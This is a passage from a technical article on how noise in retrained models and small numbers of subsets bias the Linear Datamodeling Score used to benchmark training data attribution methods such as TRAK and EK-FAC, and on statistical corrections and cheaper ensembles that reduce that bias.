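The median ratio across queries was 3.43 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 on QNLI and 0.39 on WikiText-2. So on CIFAR-10, a new seed typically changes the output more than a new random half of the data does. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 networks start from random parameters, while BERT and GPT-2 start from pretrained ones. Nguyen and colleagues had also found more noise when the initialisation varied.

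The table shows what a true Pearson correlation of 0.50 would look like at these ratios.

| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even a perfect method would score only 0.77 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds, and 0.48 with one.

Benchmarks differ widely in the number of seeds they use. Park and colleagues usually used five seeds per subset and noted lower scores in a side experiment that used one. Bae and colleagues used 20 seeds on CIFAR-10 but five on the text tasks. They used as many as they could run because the scores of TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE rose as they added seeds. The quanda benchmark library trains one model on each of 100 subsets by default, according to its documentation page *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*. The *dattri* benchmark also used one model per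 subset.

### Which comparisons survive

A benchmark tests every method against the same retrained models, so for any one query the noise shrinks all the methods' correlations by the same factor. In the 2023 comparison on CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.271 and TracIn scored 0.056. Correcting both with the median ratio gives about 0.35 and 0.07, and TRAK still scores nearly five times as high.

Noise can change the order of two methods only if they do well on different queries. Suppose method A has true correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 on two queries, and method B has 0.3 and 0.6. B has the higher average, 0.45 compared with 0.40. If noise halves the correlations on the second query and leaves the first alone, the measured averages are 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B. Noise is unlikely to have such an extreme effect in a comparison over 2,000 queries, but it could matter when two methods have nearly equal averages.

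Comparisons between datasets are much less reliable. With 100 networks, TRAK scored 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI. With the median ratios and five seeds per subset, the corrected scores are about 0.54 and 0.60. Noise in the retrained models would then account for about two thirds of the gap, and the uncorrected scores would overstate how much better TRAK works on text than on images.

The published confidence intervals do not reflect how much training noise lowers the scores. Park et al. and Bae et al. both computed their intervals by resampling the subsets, and every resample contains the same amount of training noise. The interval around TRAK's score of 0.271 is ±0.004, far too narrow to include the corrected value of 0.35.

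Noise in the retrained models does not explain every difference between benchmarks. Quirke and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.257 for EK-FAC on GPT-2, a little over half of the 0.464 in the 2026 study. At the ratio for WikiText-2, using one seed instead of five would lower 0.464 only to about 0.41. The rest of the gap probably comes from other differences between the experiments, such as the 2026 study averaging scores over ten models.

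### Correcting the score with two seeds

The obvious remedy is to train more models on each subset, but with a fixed budget this leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it:

1. Train at least two models on each subset.
2. Compute the variance between seeds within each subset, and average it over the subsets. This estimates σ_ε².
3. Average the outputs for each subset, compute the variance of these averages across subsets, and subtract σ_ε²/R. This estimates σ_F².
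4. Compute the correlation again with the smaller variance.

Suppose σ_F² is 1 and σ_ε² is 3.43, as for a typical CIFAR-10 query. Outputs averaged over two seeds then have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2, or about 2.7, and a true correlation of 0.50 is measured as 0.30. Subtracting the 3.43/2 from the variance brings the correlation back to 0.50.

On CIFAR-10, the two-seed correction removed much of the error that remained after averaging over 20 seeds without it. In theory, its advantage should grow with the number of retrained models. The proven bound on the error shrinks inversely with the square root of that number when the correction is used, but only with the cube root under simple averaging, even with the best choice of R. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many models with the correction and 1,000 times as many without it.

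To get a score comparable with published five-seed results, including their noise, an experimenter can compute the noise-free correlation from two seeds and divide it by √(1 + λ/5). Reaching a typical error of about 0.01 this way required 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrained models than training five per subset, depending on the dataset and method.

### Noise in the attribution scores

Attribution scores also depend on chance. They vary with the training run that produced the model, and with the random projection in TRAK or the sampled labels in EK-FAC. Averaging the scores over E independently trained models reduces this noise, and the formula has the same form as before:

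**correlation with E models ≈ limit / √(1 + c/E)**

The limit is the correlation the method would reach with an unlimited number of models, and c is the noise-to-signal ratio of its predictions.

TRAK's results on CIFAR-2 fit this formula well. Park and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.096 with one network, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. Fitting the formula to the first and last values gives a c of about 39 and a limit of about 0.61. It then predicts 0.205 for five networks, compared with the measured 0.203. Such a close match is partly luck, because the settings differed slightly between experiments and TRAK averages its two factors separately. Still, a c of 39 means that a single network's predictions are almost entirely noise.

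The formula also shows how much averaging over more models could raise a method's score. In the FashionMNIST test of SOURCE, going from one model to ten raised EK-FAC's LDS from 0.30 to 0.45, with an implied limit of about 0.48. SOURCE rose from 0.46 to 0.53, with an implied limit of 0.54. TracIn rose only from 0.20 to 0.21 and had almost no room to improve further. More averaging would therefore not change the ranking of the three methods.

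TRAK's limit is harder to estimate. Averaging ten models can multiply a correlation by at most √10, or about 3.2, and TRAK's correlation rose by about that much, from 0.08 to 0.26. Noise still dominated its scores, so its limit with more models could be far above 0.26. A single-model TRAK score is a poor guide to how an ensemble would perform, and comparing it with another method's ensemble score puts TRAK at a disadvantage.

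Vary and colleagues use the formula to predict the LDS of large ensembles from small ones. They estimate c by subtracting one model's predictions from another's, which cancels the shared signal and leaves only noise. Two models were usually enough, although single-network TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five. The forecasts came within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2.

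Correcting for noise in the retrained models gives a fairer picture of an attribution method, because that noise comes from the test. But noise in the attribution scores affects anyone who uses the method. A developer who can train only one model has to work with TRAK's single-model scores, however well TRAK is predicted to perform with 100 models.

### Getting an ensemble for less

*Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that several models in an ensemble can come from the same training run. One of the paper's two methods applies dropout to a trained network, switching off a random 10% of the units in certain layers. Each random choice produces a slightly different model without further training.

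On three image tasks, TRAK with five trained networks and many dropout variants of each reached a higher LDS than TRAK with 25 separate networks. For a model that generates piano music, dropout variants of a single network did better than ten separate networks. Dropout variants also helped influence functions and the gradient dot product on a small MNIST network, where one network with ten variants matched ten separate networks.

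The other method adds several small LoRA adapters to each trained model and fine-tunes every adapter on a random half of the data. On the music task, one model with three adapters matched five separate models and took 78% less training time.

Reducing noise may explain only part of the gain from dropout. Deng and colleagues also tried taking the gradients from the original networks and using the dropout variants only to compute TRAK's weight, 1 − c, where c is the model's probability for the correct class. This worked about as well and roughly halved the time to compute the scores. Dropout probably makes a network less confident about examples it has memorised, which would keep their weights from falling almost to zero.

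These experiments measured the LDS with 50 retrained models, one for each random half of the training data. The values are therefore probably too low, but the comparisons between ensembles should hold because every ensemble was scored against the same retrained models.

### Too few subsets

The Spearman correlation has a bias of its own when the number of subsets, M, is small. On average, it misses the true value ρ by

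**3(τ − ρ) / (M + 1)**

where τ is Kendall's correlation. For moderate positive correlations, τ is usually smaller than ρ, so the bias pulls the score towards zero. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, then ρ is 0.483 and τ is 0.333. The average measured score is 0.39 with four subsets, 0.44 with ten and 0.478 with 100.

This error is negligible in most published benchmarks, which use 50 subsets or more, but it matters with fewer subsets. Averaging over thousands of queries cancels much of the random error but none of the bias, which made up most of the error in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

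A formula from 1948 removes the bias:

**corrected score = [(M + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall] / (M − 2)**

In the earlier example with four subsets, the Spearman correlation was 0.8. The two rankings agreed on five of the six pairs, so Kendall's correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The corrected score is (5 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.67) / 2 = 1.0, even though the method ranked one pair wrongly. The correction is right on average, but it can be far off for a single query.

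In a CIFAR-10 experiment averaged over 2,000 queries, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2% of the score. However, the experiment retrained 40 networks per subset, so even the four-subset test used 160 models. Vary and colleagues found similar gains with five networks per subset on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, for TRAK, EK-FAC and SOURCE.

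### What the corrections assume

The noise correction requires at least two seeds per subset, so applying it to an existing one-seed benchmark requires training more models. It also assumes that the seeds used for retraining are independent of those used to compute the attribution scores, which is easy to arrange.

Normality is a less certain assumption. The noise formulas apply to the Pearson correlation, while the LDS uses Spearman's. Vary and colleagues convert one into the other with

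**Spearman = (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson / 2)**

which is exact if the predictions and expected outputs follow a joint normal distribution. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method, ensemble size and number of seeds, the measured difference between the two correlations was within 0.006 of what normality predicts. The largest errors were on WikiText-2, where the outputs moved further from a normal distribution as the experimenters averaged more seeds. The WikiText-2 models also reused the same 20 seeds for every subset, although the proofs assume that the results for different subsets are independent.

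The correction leaves some of the shrinkage in place for the noisiest queries, those with λ/R above 3. Subtracting an overestimate of the noise could leave almost no variance and produce a correlation that is far too high, so the experiments never reduced the variance to less than a quarter of its measured value.

Nobody can observe the noise-free LDS directly, so the study estimated its reference values by applying the same correction to a separate set of seeds. A small error therefore partly reflects the correction's consistency across seeds, not its accuracy. The uncorrected scores provide a better check. As the number of subsets grew, they levelled off near the values the attenuation formula predicted for each number of seeds.

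A method's benchmark score can still be below 1 after every correction, either because the scores it gives to training examples are wrong or because the effect of a group of examples is not the sum of their individual effects. On random halves of CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels lost very little accuracy by summing individual scores, so most of the gradient methods' remaining shortfall on that task must come from errors in their scores.
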